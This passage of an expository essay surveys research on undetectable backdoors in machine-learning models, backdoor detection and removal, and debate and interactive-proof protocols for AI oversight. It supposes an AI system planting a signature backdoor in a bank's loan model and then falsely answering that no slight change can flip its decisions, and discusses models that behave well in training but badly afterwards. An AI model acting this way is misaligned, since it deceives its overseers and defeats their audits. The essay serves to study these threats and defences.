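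How that conjecture failed is more worrying than the 1%. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft on why people believed these conjectures. It gives two reasons, besides personal opinion, for believing P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for one would solve everything in NP. Only the first kind of reason applied to 3SUM, because no comparable theorem ties it to a whole class of problems. The conjectures about factoring and planted cliques also rest mainly on failed attempts to find fast algorithms, so they deserve less confidence than they did before October.

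Other 2026 results confirmed that certain problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture, the claim that even approximate solutions to certain puzzles are NP-hard to find. Aaronson reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of an n × n table, takes at least exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but it applies only to circuits that add and multiply. A real opponent can also compare numbers and choose its next step based on the result, and it can look for a shortcut that works only on typical tables.

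P versus NP is still open, and in December Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon. A proof that P ≠ NP would make Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem unconditional for deterministic opponents. It would rule out Algorithmica in the strict sense, but Heuristica would still be possible.

The cryptography news bears more directly on planted falsehoods. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 leaves open whether factoring is affected, but rules out any effect on the quantum-resistant standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat in one notice, while three federal bodies said the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Public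 progress on factoring is less dramatic. Weis's 896-bit record in September came from adapting existing software to faster hardware, which shortens the time needed to factor a number without changing how quickly that time grows as numbers get larger.

A fast factoring algorithm would make the RSA-2048 debate easy for the honest side, but a dishonest debater would then plant a flaw using a different problem. Hash functions, random networks and lattices don't depend on factoring, and planting flaws becomes impossible in general only if every candidate for a one-way function fails. Even then we might be in Pessiland, where one-way functions don't exist but some problems are still hard on average. A dishonest debater there can still make arguments that are hard to refute, but without knowing where the flaws are.

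Surprising results on lattices also appeared in November. A group of cryptographers assessed these results, which came from Anthropic, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. When one of the two parameters that set the lattice's size is fixed, the algorithm runs in time n^O(log n), which is only slightly more than polynomial. The NIST standards use such lattices, but attacking even the smallest of them this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These attacks use the refutation of ETH, so that refutation has already had some effect on cryptography.

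Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. Ajtai's random tables are of this unstructured type. A dishonest debater can therefore hide a flaw in a false claim about such a table at least as well as before 2026, if the debater can give the judge a reason to care about the table.

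## What do undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models show?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that nobody else can feasibly detect, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

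### Two kinds of auditor

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One trains a model and also outputs a key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input that the model classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time auditor A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here h is a model from the honest training procedure, h̃ is a backdoored one, and A outputs 1 to flag a model as backdoored. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, the security parameter, so A flags both kinds of model almost equally often.

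A black-box auditor can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs, while a white-box auditor gets the model's complete description, including every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because someone who has the weights can also run the model.

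The 2022 theorem for black-box auditors covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input would require forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check and conclude that there is a backdoor, but still can't find an input that triggers it.

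The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. The main one covers random Fourier features, a method that gives the network one hidden layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. The backdoor is undetectable if at least one of two standard lattice problems is infeasible even for quantum computers. These problems concern arbitrary lattices, so the attacks on structured lattices that cryptographers assessed in November 2026 don't refute the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero unless its input is positive. That result relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, which rests on the planted-clique conjecture.

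In the random-feature construction, the company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Planting the backdoor therefore takes about as much computation as honest training, but detecting it would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

### Extensions to deeper networks

According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), the white-box theorems apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so the auditor knows exactly what an honest model should look like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models.

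Kalavasis and colleagues later showed how to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This obfuscation is still impractical, and the construction requires honest models to contain scrambled programs too, which ordinary models don't.

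*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a construction that avoids obfuscation and allows networks of any depth, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n inputs to m values, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. An attacker with the key can change any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. The attacker could use such a pair to make an image-comparison system treat two different images as a match.

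Here even an auditor with unlimited computation can't reliably detect the backdoor. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m values, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 1% when the layer compresses a million inputs to 100 values. But in the paper's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 values, and √(m/n) is about 57%, so the theorem guarantees little at that size.

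| Result | Models covered | What the auditor sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a faint, sparse pattern is hard |
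| Bogdanov and colleagues | Any depth, under three conditions | The full description of the model | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for the key to be useful |

The last entry shows that a backdoor can be undetectable without giving the key holder any special power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the lattice-based construction from 2022 has this weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model. So if the company claimed that no tiny change to an application could flip the model's decision, an opponent could refute the claim with an example without learning whether the model had a backdoor.

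In the 2026 construction, the key does give its holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues tested a single layer that compressed 100 inputs to 10 values. Using the key, they produced two inputs whose outputs differed by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms only got the difference down to 0.03. But they acknowledge that backdoors as strong as the ones they tested are no longer statistically undetectable. It is plausible that no efficient test can find them, but nobody has proved this.

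### Catching the backdoor in use

A defender may not need to inspect the whole model. It might be enough to recognise a suspicious input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
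3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The trigger x* has to be chosen at random in step 2, because an attacker that knew x* before choosing f could pick an f that already had a backdoor there and produce f* by moving the backdoor elsewhere. The defender would then see a backdoored function in both cases and could only guess which one it had.

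With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a million games, ignoring constants.

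The defender wins by relearning the function from small random samples of its behaviour. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so a majority vote among the relearned functions usually gives the original answer on x*. If the function the defender was given answers differently, the defender reports a backdoor. The general version of this method takes exponential time, but only polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable.

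Sometimes a defender can do better by reading the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in a trillion. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1/2²⁰, so it reaches one of these leaves less than 0.1% of the time.

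The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If those leaves have depths a and b respectively, such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. The trigger was random, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must then be above 20. The defender can catch the backdoor by running the tree once and checking whether the leaf is unusually deep.

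But no such method works for every kind of program if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, when the program can be any polynomial-size circuit, a polynomial-time attacker can insert backdoors that no polynomial-time defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing.

This is worse than an obfuscated argument in one respect. A judge can directly check a false leaf once an honest debater points to it, but the defender in this game already has the suspicious input and still can't tell whether the function's answer is wrong.

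### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove backdoors without having to detect them, and to do no harm if there are none. It starts with an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping around as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common result will almost certainly be correct, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

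A similar method works for models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input that an attacker may have tampered with, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with it and extrapolates from the model's outputs there. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of variables, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows at least in proportion to the number of variables.

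This method loses precision. With 1,000 variables, it guarantees an error below 1 only if the original model's error is at most 1/20,000 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for functions built from a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees.

The defender can clean a model without trusting it, but has to know something about the correct labels. It can check the model's average accuracy on a few random examples. But if the correct labels have no structure, the model's outputs on other inputs give no information about the correct label for the input in question, and cleaning the model takes about as many examples as training a new one.

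This suggests that an honest debater could sometimes get a correct answer by asking random related questions, without finding the flaw in the opponent's argument. The method works for addition because the debater can turn any sum into random sums whose answers determine the original answer. There is no obvious way to do the same with a question about melting ice.

### How close is a backdoor to an obfuscated argument?

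Someone who plants a backdoor has a key, at least at first, and a defender might obtain it. Christiano and colleagues note that in their construction for circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. A dishonest debater in the factoring debate has no such secret for an opponent to obtain.

The 2026 construction shows that a neural network can contain something equally hard to find when nobody has a key. Every backdoored model of that type has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Honestly trained models are statistically almost the same as the backdoored ones, so nearly all of them must have such pairs too, but finding a pair is infeasible if the lattice assumption holds. As with Ajtai's random tables, a debater who planted nothing could falsely claim that an honestly trained model has no such pairs, and nobody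 could give a counterexample.

Unlike a white-box auditor, who can't tell whether a model contains a backdoor, an honest debater already knows that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false. A dishonest debater therefore only has to hide where the flaw is, not that one exists.

The signature backdoor is a closer match when the auditor can read the weights, because the auditor may then know that the backdoor exists but be unable to trigger it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* mentions a similar construction for language models. That backdoor isn't fully undetectable, but no polynomial-time attacker can trigger it, even with access to the weights.

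An auditor who notices a signature check in a loan model can reject the model, because an honest loan model doesn't need one. This stops working if honest models contain the same suspicious parts, as they do in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues.

A company planting a backdoor also has more freedom than a debater usually has, because a debater must answer someone else's question. Almost any random numbers will work in the first layer of a random-feature network, so the company can choose ones that suit its purpose without making the model less accurate.

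As with the program that secretly deletes files, this difference disappears if the question is about something the debater built. Suppose the bank asks the company's AI system whether any slight change to an application can flip the loan model's decision. The system could plant a signature backdoor and then answer "no". If the honest training procedure produces models that slight changes can't fool, an opponent without the key cannot feasibly find a counterexample.

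A judge, however, can ask for more than the finished model. In the random-feature construction, seeing the random numbers doesn't help, because the tampered ones look like honest ones. But if the bank supplies the numbers and gets proof that the company used them, the company can't plant this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this defence, as well as having several parties generate the numbers together, which works if at least one is honest. They warn that proving a training run was correct takes considerably more work than the run itself. Such a proof also doesn't solve the problem when the company contributes its expertise, because the bank then can't specify in advance what honest training would be.

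Other defenses are less reliable. The bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can quickly convert a network into one of similar size that behaves identically and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The bank could also average the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of an application. This protects against backdoors triggered by small changes to the application, but an attacker who knows how much the bank alters the copies can prepare one triggered by a larger change.

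The relevance rule for debates lets an opponent replace the debater's number N with another, which resembles the bank's choice of random numbers. The undetectability theorems assume a fixed set of evidence, so they don't rule out such defences.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The theorems settle part of the question of how much work it takes to build a hidden flaw. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a skilled person can hide a flaw in a working model with little more work than it takes to train the model, and finding the flaw can be infeasible. The theorems don't give the probability that ordinary training, or an ordinary argument about physics, will produce such a flaw.

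Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of a worry that AI systems might behave well in training and badly once they detect that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to understand. Their positive results may not apply to trained models either. The defender in their game benefits from the random choice of trigger, whereas a model that learned to recognise the end of training would have a trigger shaped by its architecture and data. But developers can examine the whole training process, which is far more than the defender in the game receives.

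## Does writing out every step make lying harder than refuting?

In recursive debate, a dishonest debater can defend a tree with a million leaves by writing 60 subclaims. Nearly all of the argument stays unwritten, and a flaw could be anywhere in the unwritten part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that if the debater has to write out every step, the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

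### One transcript, one disputed step

The motivating example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

In their model, the debaters argue about the result of a fixed set of instructions, M, that everyone can see. Carrying out M takes T steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others put a small question to the judgement oracle, which stands in for a human judge. The debaters predict what people would answer, and only the judge consults real people. The debate has three stages:

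1. One debater claims that M ends in "yes" and writes a transcript with the result of all T steps.
2. The other debater names one step that it considers false.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one question to a person. If the step is correct, the writer of the transcript wins. Otherwise the opponent wins.

Suppose M is the Fermat test and the number is again 8051. The test takes twelve steps, each a squaring that is sometimes followed by a doubling, and the correct remainders are 8, 128, 564, 163, 2416, 162, 4182, 4704, 3468, 6881, 460, 2274. A debater who wants 8051 to pass needs the last entry to be 1, so it might copy the first eleven entries and then write 1. The honest debater carries out the same steps and names the first entry that differs from its own. That entry must be false, because the two transcripts agree on everything before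 it. The judge squares 460, divides by 8051 and gets a remainder of 2274, not 1.

The table omits constant factors. Here l is the length of a question to the oracle, S is the amount of memory M uses, and K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers.

| Version | Honest debater's steps | Judge's steps | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
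| Repeated halving | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Uncertain judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The factor of log T comes from keeping track of positions in the computation. It is about 20 for a million steps.

The halving version is for a judge who can't jump to one place in a long transcript. One debater states what the computation's memory should contain at the halfway point, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. This looks like the prime-counting debate, but here the opponent can find the correct halfway state by running M.

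### Why a hidden flaw gains nothing

A dishonest debater has to write T entries, and the honest debater can find a false one in about T log T steps. Finding the flaw can therefore take more work than building the argument, but only by a small factor. Knowing a secret factor or the key to a backdoor doesn't help the liar, because the honest debater can repeat the computation and compare the results without knowing the secret.

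The RSA-2048 argument fails under this rule. If the instructions are to try every possible factor, the transcript would need about 10³⁰⁸ entries, which nobody could write. If the instructions are to run a primality test, the transcript has a few thousand entries, and the honest debater can check them all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the honest side's ability to find the flaw from the assumption that an honest debater can carry out all of M, including predicting what people would answer at each step. They acknowledge that this assumption may credit AI systems with too much. The judge's answers also have to be right. If people reliably accept a certain kind of false step, the honest debater gains nothing by pointing it out, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such errors as a weak point for debate.

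### When the debater proposes the solution

Users often want an answer without knowing how to get it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and wants the AI to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification a witness, meaning a proposed solution that someone can check. M then checks that each step is clearly justified and carries out the plan. The debaters use the same transcript protocol as before and need about the same resources.

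An opponent can refute a bad plan by finding one step where it fails, without proving that no good plan exists. But the figures for the work required leave out finding the witness, which the theorem assumes the honest debater already has. If the question is whether RSA-2048 has a factor and the only acceptable witness is a factor, an honest debater who doesn't have one can't win.

### When people would disagree

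Reviewers may disagree about whether a caffeine study has a clear flaw, so the version for uncertain judgements treats each answer as random, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person.

Suppose the debater writing the transcript says that 75% of people would see a flaw. To fill in the entry, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. The entry is "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. If at least one of them picks its number at random, the other can't influence the outcome. The opponent can stop the debate if it thinks the 75% is wrong. The judge then asks many people, and the writer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

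Small errors in these percentages could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on their effect. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" must change by less than K times δ. Later protocols have a related stability condition.

An average passes easily. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the expected share of "yes" answers moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. Asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does much worse. The same change has about a 43% chance of reversing the result, so K is at least 432. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a question this sensitive to small changes hardly has a meaningful answer.

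The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but with the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million of them to settle one disputed step. A tighter proof could surely reduce that number, but doubling K would still quadruple it. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the tolerance for small errors also lets a debater shift its percentages slightly up or down to convey something the judge never asked about, and still win. The amount of information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't make a false answer win, but the transcript can be biased even when the verdict is correct. The paper's partial remedy is to look for deviations that persist over many rounds.

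### The short route and the long one

The theorem covers only computations that a person could check by reading the whole transcript. An AI may reach the same answer by a much shorter method that people can't follow, such as a habit learned from training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the readable version might then be as long as the training data.

We can expect a readable version to exist because human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists widely believe that any reasonable kind of computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can be very large. If the readable version takes t¹⁰⁰ steps where the AI takes t, ten steps for the AI become 10¹⁰⁰ in the transcript, too many for even an honest debater to write out.

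The post's model of this situation has two oracles, H for the human judge and D for the AI's own heuristics. Each answers a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and D can answer everything that H can and more. If D can answer a question z, a program that consults only H can reach the same answer in about c(|z|) steps, where c is a cost function and |z| is the length of z.

Suppose the AI's route has 1,000 steps, each a question to D, and spelling out any one of them for people takes another 1,000 steps. The full readable transcript has a million steps. A debate with two levels tries to avoid writing it:

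1. The first debater writes the 1,000-step transcript, using D's answers.
2. The opponent names a false step, say number 617.
3. The first debater spells out step 617 in 1,000 steps that people can judge.
4. The opponent names one of these.
5. The judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

Each debater works through about 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels of the same size, each works through about 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

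This works if D answers the questions correctly. The honest opponent consults its own heuristics on all 1,000 questions and sees that the answer to number 617 is wrong. But suppose D's answer to every question is "I don't know". The dishonest debater can still give 1,000 confident answers, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. If the opponent picks a step at random, it has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one. The dishonest debater then spells that step out correctly and wins.

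The transcript is complete at this level, but the opponent can no longer check its entries with little work. To be sure of finding the false one, it would have to spell out all 1,000 steps, producing the million steps that the two-level debate was meant to avoid. That is 500 times the work of the short debate, which a well-resourced opponent might manage, but with four levels the factor is 250 million.

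The factoring debate fits this model, and each question to D is a claim about one interval. The dishonest debater bluffs by claiming that D knows the answers, and the planted numbers described earlier were an attempt to expose this bluff.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much the judge has to read. For a circuit with a million gates, their bound is 23 bits, which comes from the transcript protocol. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

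The judge can't do much better. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions the judge could ever read. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by only three bits.

In the circuit case, the honest debater finds the false gate by evaluating the circuit once. The paper's broader result, which covers everything that efficient debate can decide, takes much more work, because the debaters must first play out an ordinary debate optimally. They then use a transcript to shorten only the judge's final calculation, so the opponent in the prime-counting debate would still need the true counts. The paper assumes that debaters have unlimited computation, so the honest side can always find the flaw. It leaves open whether such short checks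 are possible when the debaters' computation is limited.

### Checking without an opponent

If the honest side can't find a flaw, we may not need an honest opponent. An interactive proof has only one AI, the prover, which tries to convince a weaker checker by answering its questions.

Classical interactive proofs can verify anything in PSPACE with one untrusted prover. They translate the computation into polynomials and test these at random points, which requires a mathematical description of every step. Nobody has such a description of human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to verify them all.

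Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough under either of two extra conditions. One is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if someone changes a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. The simplest version of their protocol works like this:

1. The prover runs the entire computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
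2. It proves, by an existing cryptographic method, that it has a list with this fingerprint and that the computation ends in "yes" when it uses the answers on the list.
3. The checker picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the checker puts the same questions to the real oracle.

If ε is 1%, the checker asks 200 questions, whether the list has a million entries or a billion. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the checker misses all of them at most 13% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. If fewer than 1% are false, the result is still correct.

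Random checks are enough, so nobody has to find a particular flaw. But the condition excludes the kind of obfuscated argument Barnes and Christiano described. If one false answer in a million can reverse the conclusion, ε has to be below one in a million, and the checker would ask more than two million questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose the result depends on every one of a million questions, and eleven people answer each. The prover can reverse an answer by changing six of the eleven million responses, a smaller fraction than the one in a million it would have to change if one person answered each question. The paper leaves open how to turn redundancy into a formal guarantee.

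The oracle must also be a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so a false answer anywhere changes the prover's polynomial almost everywhere. The prover commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for the answers, and the checker tests whether they match at one random point, with a single question to the oracle. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible test points, the chance of missing a mismatch is below 1 in 10³⁰ if the cryptography holds.

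Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, so this could help check an AI's use of a database. But for human judgement, the random test point usually doesn't correspond to any question you could ask a person.

The fingerprints in these protocols depend on the same kind of hardness that lets a liar plant flaws. A prover who could find two lists with the same fingerprint could change its answers after seeing which ones the checker had picked. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues also have versions that don't need cryptography, but these versions take the checker more time.

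Chen and colleagues' protocols remove the need for an opponent, but they all require the prover to run the full computation that the checker specifies. If the readable version of an argument has 10³⁰ steps, the prover can't run it. Chen and colleagues also leave open what to do when nobody can write the instructions for the task.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, offer an approach that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever answers the questions put to the oracle digitally signs each answer, and the prover shows the checker that every answer it used has a valid signature. The prover would then have to forge a signature to use a false answer, even if the whole conclusion depends on that one answer. When the oracle is a laboratory instrument or a database, trusted hardware or staff can do the signing. When it is a person,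 the checker has little work to do, but the person has to answer every question in the computation.

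## Can the honest side win without finding the flaw?

Checking signed answers works only if somebody has already answered every question in the argument. Recursive debate avoids that work, but the opponent has to be able to locate a false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to remove this requirement. The opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack, and the debater who wrote the argument has to show where those probabilities are wrong. The paper appeared in June 2025, and a July 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem.

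### One round

The debater who writes the argument is the prover, and its opponent is the estimator. The prover opens by answering the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for working out the claim from its subclaims, such as "all of them must be true".
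2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. It also says how the possibilities fit together, for example that exactly one subclaim is false.
3. A trusted program uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true-or-false answers, applies the rule, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

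After the last round, the judge settles the remaining claim directly and the program compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

In this zero-sum game, the prover gains if an estimate is wrong in the direction the prover named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 60% and the prover said this was too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80%, the prover gains an average of 0.2 times that round's stake.

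Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may know no better than the reviewer where they are. Under the classic rules, the reviewer would have to find one. Here the reviewer can instead give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the programmer cannot reliably say which of those probabilities is too low. To get higher estimates, the programmer has to supply good tests.

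### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose the main claim is false because exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which one. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. The main claim requires all ten to be true, so these estimates are consistent with the estimate of zero, and the prover gains nothing by comparing them.

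The prover now picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, and the estimate was too low by 0.1. The other time it is false, and the estimate was too high by 0.9. The prover's average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also gives zero.

In the second round, the prover breaks the chosen subclaim into ten more. If the subclaim is true, all ten are true, and if it is false, one of them is false. The estimator therefore assigns a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false, which gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover's average gain is now 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero again.

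An opponent guessing blindly in classic recursive debate would reach the false claim in only one of a hundred such debates and would lose the rest. The estimator doesn't need to reach it, because it assigns every claim the same probability of being false, which takes almost no computation. The prover can then gain an advantage only by knowing more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

The factoring argument fails for the same reason. RSA-2048 is known to be composite, so the estimator assigns the main claim a probability of zero. It uses where factors tend to be to estimate how likely each of the prover's intervals is to contain one. To exploit these estimates, the prover would need to know something about where the factors actually are.

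### What stops the estimator from doubting everything

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true argument by claiming that one of ten true subclaims is false, without saying which. Each of its probabilities is then wrong by only 0.1, but its verdict on the main claim is completely wrong. An honest prover can still gain from this if small errors about the subclaims can't affect the conclusion too much.

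Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. It is defined in terms of each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its overall chance of being true, regardless of whether the other subclaims are true. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever every marginal probability is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. With ρ = 2, an estimator that is wrong by 1 about the main claim must either give inconsistent probabilities or be wrong by at least 1/2 about some subclaim.

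The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level to make up for the shrinking errors. If ρ = 2 and the tree is three levels deep, the stake is 1/8 for the main claim, 1/4 for its subclaims, 1/2 for their subclaims, and 1 for the claim that the judge settles. The prover also receives an opening reward of 1/16 if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's opening probability.

If the main claim is true and the estimator gives it a probability of zero, the estimator can do one of two things next:

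- **Switch to the truth at once.** Its probabilities for the subclaims then imply that the main claim is true, which contradicts its opening estimate by 1. The prover gains 1 × 1/8.
- **Keep its story consistent.** It must then be wrong by at least 1/2 about some subclaim, by 1/4 about one below that, and by 1/8 about the last. The prover follows the largest error down the tree, and when the judge settles the last claim, it gains at least 1/8 × 1.

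The estimator loses at least 1/8 either way, and a mixture of the two doesn't help. To see this in general, number the levels from d for the main claim down to 0 for the claim that the judge settles, and let e_k be the size of the estimator's error about the claim at level k. On average, an honest prover gains at least

(e_k − ρe_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1)

from the comparison at each level above 0, and e_0 from the judge's answer. When we add these up, everything cancels except e_d/ρ^d. The opening payment adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), and since ρ is never less than 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

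This result, the first half of the main theorem, holds against every estimator, even one with unlimited computation. But the honest prover must be able to find a ρ-stable argument and must know the correct answer to every subclaim the argument could lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second condition A-provability, where A is the set of strategies available to the prover.

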